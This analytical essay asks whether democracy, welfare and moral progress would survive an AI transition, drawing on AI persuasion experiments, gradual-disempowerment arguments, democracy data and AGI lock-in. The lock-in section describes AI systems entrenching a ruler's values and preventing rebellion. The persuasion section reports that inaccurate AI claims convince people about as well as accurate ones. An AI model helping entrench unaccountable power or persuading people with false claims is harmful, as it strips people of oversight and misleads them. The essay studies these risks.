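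The thought experiment assumes that the need for decisions grows in step with technology. This seems right for weapons but less so for many other inventions, since a hundred better battery designs may need no more public debate than one. It also assumes that people can't make up for lost time, but a government could assign more officials to a problem or use AI to summarise evidence and draft rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a lot, but they expect human thinking and institutional schedules to remain a limit. The thought experiment illustrates this limit but can't show how tight it would be. It also assumes that AI will bring a century of technology in a decade.

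### AI that mediates and persuades

AI might help people reach agreement faster. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published tests of an AI mediator in *Science*. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support. The members then criticised the draft they preferred, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to statements written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

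A mediation tool like this could save a citizens' assembly many hours of drafting, but it would save much less time on a reform that has to wait for an election or a court. Agreement isn't evidence that a group is right, because people who share a false belief can easily agree on a statement that contains it. To test for better judgement, researchers could ask groups questions whose answers become known later, and check whether mediation makes the groups more accurate.

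AI is also good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first three, about 4,000 people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers.

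When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A lasting change of 1.9 points from one conversation, typically of about 14 minutes, is still large compared with the 0.24 points by which the median attitude in Rosenfeld's data changed each year. The comparison is rough, because one figure measures average agreement and the other the share of people who hold a view. The researchers also paid their online volunteers to take part, and a campaign would find it much harder to hold the public's attention for 14 minutes.

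These results are good evidence that AI could change people's minds faster, which is the part of social change that responds to effort, but they don't show which way opinion would move. Rival campaigns with equally persuasive systems might largely cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI companies could then gain influence by deciding which positions their systems will argue for.

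The experiments also give a reason not to assume that people who are persuaded are judging better. AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that an AI or human persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

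## Whether past social gains depend on conditions AI would alter

AI that changes people's minds quickly could move opinion in any direction, so a forecaster also needs to know why past social change went the way it did. Over the last two centuries, every country banned slavery, nearly all gave women the vote, and many began to pay for schools and pensions. These gains may not outlast an AI transition if they happened because governments and employers needed ordinary people. But if people made them by reasoning their way to better moral views, AI that reasons well could bring more.

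### Why rulers shared power

On the material explanation, values and institutions follow from how people make a living. The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society gets its energy limits how people can organise themselves, and that the values suited to that organisation tend to win out. Foragers, who own little and move often, mostly dislike hierarchy. Farming societies mostly accepted kings, forced labour and the rule of men over women. Societies that burn fossil fuels need mobile, educated workers, and most people in them favour democracy and equality between the sexes. If Morris is right, an economic change as large as the AI transition would probably change values too, and not necessarily for the better.

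The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson look more narrowly at what the rich stood to lose from democracy, which lets the poor vote to tax them. In a farming society, the rich own land, which a government can easily divide among the people who work it. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also needed educated workers, so they gained from some things voters wanted, such as public schools. And workers crowded into cities could organise strikes more easily than scattered farmers could.

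Governments' need for armies also helped extend the vote. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on the rise of democracy, reports that most European countries introduced universal suffrage around major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers and higher taxes. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the driving force, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, since unarmed citizens can still threaten a government with a general strike.

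If these explanations are right, democracy depends on conditions that are only about 200 years old. Full automation would remove most of them. Strikes would lose their force, armies would not need conscripts, and employers would have no use for an educated workforce. The rich might also have more to fear from voters, because most people would live on welfare payments and could demand a much larger share.

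Some forecasters add that nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years before democracy spread. This is weaker evidence, because those were farming societies, and we can't learn much from their history about what follows an industrial society. Some social trends, such as democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in Europe, reversed after a century or two, while others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer. Without a proper count of such trends, the case against democracy's survival depends mostly on whether the material explanation is correct.

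### Institutions that can run without people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to the economy and culture. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI improves only in small steps and never tries to seize power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing about these systems guarantees it.
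2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems spread from one system to another, as when a company uses its profits to lobby for weaker laws.
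6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to survive.

AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to look after its workers. Suppose a country's income is 100 and workers receive 60, about their share in the United States over the last century. A flat tax of 30% raises 18 from wages and 12 from other income, so the government has a strong reason to keep workers healthy and skilled. AI then triples the country's income to 300, while wages fall to 30. The same tax now raises 90, but only 9 of that comes from wages. The government can afford to treat people much better than before, but it would lose at most a tenth of its revenue by neglecting them.

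It is less clear that voting would lose its power. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. Votes might protect everyone else in the same way. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and so have their own reason to support that spending. A government that needed neither taxes nor soldiers from its citizens could also take away their votes more easily.

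Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people comfortable but warn that it would make citizens more dependent on the state as the state became less dependent on them.

Rising wages early in an AI transition would not rule out a later fall. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines eventually do everything. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified version in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a forecast that extended the early trend would wrongly predict rising wages.

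*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. If AI never learned to do some essential work, governments and firms would still need people, so the bottlenecks that hold back automated research could also preserve some human influence.

### Reasoning towards wider concern

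In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning widens the circle of those whose interests people consider. Altruism began with relatives and small groups. But someone who defends their conduct to the rest of the group has to give reasons that others could accept, and "it benefits me" isn't one. Once people agree that their own interests count no more than their neighbours', they have to explain why strangers' interests should count for less. Singer thinks that differences of tribe, race or species don't justify this.

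The treatment of animals gives this view some support. Animals cannot strike or vote, but many countries have laws against cruelty to them. Those laws are usually weakest where harsh treatment is profitable, as in factory farming. Moral argument seems to have changed people's attitudes toward animals much more than it has changed practices that are expensive to give up.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, goes further and argues that societies are discovering objective moral truths. He points out that many societies have moved over centuries towards liberal values, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and most governments abolished torture. Huemer argues that emotions, genes and local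 culture alone would not explain why societies keep moving in the same direction. He thinks the explanation is that people are slowly coming to recognise what is right, much as they learn mathematics.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the shift is easier to explain without objective moral truths. The historical record can't easily settle this. Huemer lists when 49 countries abolished slavery, but those countries did not decide independently. Britain, for example, used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to end the slave trade. Industry also spread during the same two centuries, so we would expect the same convergence if the causes were material.

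Singer's mechanism could work whether or not moral truths exist, so a forecaster doesn't have to settle that question. If Singer is right, AI could speed up moral progress by adding to the effort that goes into finding inconsistencies in people's views and working out the consequences of new principles.

Developers cannot check a moral conclusion against an agreed answer, as they can in mathematics and programming. AI systems can also argue for whichever side a user chooses, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments their inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. More moral argument might therefore change opinions faster without improving them. Even a sound conclusion would have little effect if the people running governments and AI companies ignored it.

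### Concern for outsiders when life is safe

In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2016) argue that people can develop either an inclusive morality, which extends concern to outsiders, or an exclusive one, and that growing up amid signs of a threat from other groups pushes people towards the exclusive kind. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these signs include attacks, exploitation, competition for resources and disease.

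In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Inclusivist Moral Progress*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell compare the way human morality responds to its environment with the way water fleas respond to predators. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. The armour slows the fleas down and uses energy, so it benefits them only when there is danger. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. It can recede if harsh conditions return.

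On this view, AI's effect on moral progress depends on whether it makes people feel secure. Cheap medicine and plentiful goods would help. Mass unemployment or an arms race could make people feel less secure even while average income rose, and so could propaganda that convinced them of a nonexistent threat.

The change might also take decades to show. If people's views depend most on the conditions they grew up in, adults raised before the transition could keep their inclusive views for life. Surveys might then show a steady liberal trend for 20 years after its cause had disappeared.

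### Slavery, oil and lost democracies

The end of slavery in the British Empire is hard to explain by economic interest alone. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade and the colonies were still valuable when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In the 1830s, Parliament freed the slaves and paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. Religious and moral campaigns, along with slave revolts, had made slavery difficult to defend.

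Still, most British people owned no slaves and could oppose slavery without losing much. In the American South, where slavery was very profitable and slave owners held political power, ending it took a civil war. These cases suggest that moral argument works best on people who have little to lose or who are compensated for their losses. If so, it will probably be hard to persuade the owners of AI systems to share most of their income.

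Slavery also reveals a gap in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Plantation owners depended entirely on their slaves' labour, but this did not make them treat slaves well. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work, leave or organise. If employers can credibly threaten to replace workers with AI, some workers could therefore lose their influence long before AI replaces them.

States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as an example, noting that citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics and that oil money buys the loyalty of elites and the army. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens free health care and secure government jobs but very little say in how the country is run. Citizens can evidently live comfortably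 without political power, at least while their rulers choose to provide for them.

But oil doesn't always lead to autocracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still scores near the top of international rankings of democracy. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive when a government stops depending on taxpayers. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't tell from them what would happen if AI replaced those people too.

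The recent decline of democracy shows how quickly a social trend can reverse. The V-Dem Institute scores countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which combines free elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on executive power. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and estimate that 74% of people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. The size of the decline depends on how they average countries' scores.

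| What counts in the average | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | When the score was last this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Countries by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Countries by size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | more than 36% | More than 50 years ago |

The population-weighted score is now about 0.27, roughly the same as in 1978. A forecaster in 2003 who extended a straight line from the 1978 score through the new peak would have predicted about 0.49 for 2025.

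Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall, so the figure depends heavily on whether experts are right to classify India as an autocracy. The average that counts every country equally is less sensitive to how any one country is classified, and it has fallen much less.

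Earlier reversals were more violent. According to Re: Russia, an analysis site, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, thinks the current reversal is unfolding much more slowly than those of the 20th century. Germany in 1933 is a particularly difficult case for both the material and the reasoning explanations. Its government needed industrial workers and soldiers, and its universities were among the best in the world, but Germany became a dictatorship within months. Buchanan and Powell's explanation fits better, because Germans had just lived through a war, hyperinflation and mass unemployment. It fits the present decline in rich countries less well, because those countries have suffered nothing comparable, although many of their citizens may feel threatened.

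Economic development seems to protect democracies. Treisman (2021) argued that the rate of backsliding at that time was not historically unusual and that the economic characteristics of democracies explained it well. He estimated that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was extremely low. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that, from 1920 to 2019, democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. But democracy can decline a great deal even when the risk of breakdown is low. Nord and colleagues now put American democracy at its 1965 level, though they find its elections largely unaffected so far.

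This protection may not carry over into an AI transition. Nearly all of the rich democracies in these studies also relied on their citizens' work, so the studies can't easily separate the effect of wealth from the effect of needing workers. AI could make a country much richer while reducing its need for workers. The present decline doesn't show that this has begun, because it started long before AI could do much of people's work.

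### Rulers and values that could last

Whatever caused past social gains, they required societies to be able to change. Lock-in is the possibility that AI could keep a set of values or a group of rulers in place for far longer than ever before. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially everything people can do, would make this possible for millions of years or more. Their reasoning has three main steps:

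1. Computers can store a detailed description of someone's values, or a whole AI mind that understands them, and correct copying errors by checking it against backups. The values would not drift as traditions do.
2. AI systems that reliably pursued those values could do the work of officials, police and soldiers. They would not die of old age, and they would not change sides.
3. If an institution run this way was stronger than all its rivals, it could prevent rebellions and defend itself against almost any other threat.

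Portugal's dictatorship ended in 1974 when army officers overthrew it, and Spain moved to democracy after its dictator, Francisco Franco, died in 1975. An automated army would prevent a coup like Portugal's, and a ruler who left control to an AI system with his values could keep his dictatorship going after his death.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. Lock-in requires AI systems that do exactly what their designers intend over very long periods, and nobody knows how to ensure that. It also requires one institution, or a stable alliance, to prevail over all its competitors. And a ruler's instructions might not cover circumstances the ruler never imagined. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his own discussion of this "pretty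 hand-wavy".

Lock-in over the longest time spans would require extraordinary stability. A regime with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.02%, the regime would have a 98% chance of lasting a century but only about a 14% chance of lasting 10,000 years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk below one in 1.4 million, and no historical evidence could establish a risk that low. But lock-in for only a few centuries would require much less stability and would still matter a great deal.

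Lock-in could also preserve good institutions, such as a constitution that banned slavery forever, but it would preserve the mistakes of whoever designed it too. If people in 1700 had locked in their values, slavery might still be legal.

### How far to extend a social trend

The explanations give different advice about extending past gains in democracy, welfare or moral concern.

| Why the gains happened | How far the trend can be extended |
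|---|---|
| Governments and employers needed people | Until AI can replace most workers, taxpayers and soldiers, or employers can credibly threaten it |
| People reasoned their way to better views | Through the transition and perhaps faster, if people in power listen to good arguments |
| Most people felt secure | While they still do, and possibly for a generation afterwards |

Lock-in would end the trend in all three cases, though it might preserve the gains already made. The hard cases suggest that people can work out which reforms to want by reasoning, but that material conditions strongly affect whether they get them. I therefore give the material explanation more weight for democracy and welfare than for changes in moral opinion.

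A forecast of democracy in 2040 should state how economically important it assumes people will be, because past trends in democracy can't show this. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. If labour's share fell quickly while democracy scores held steady, the scores might be steady only because institutions had not yet adjusted.
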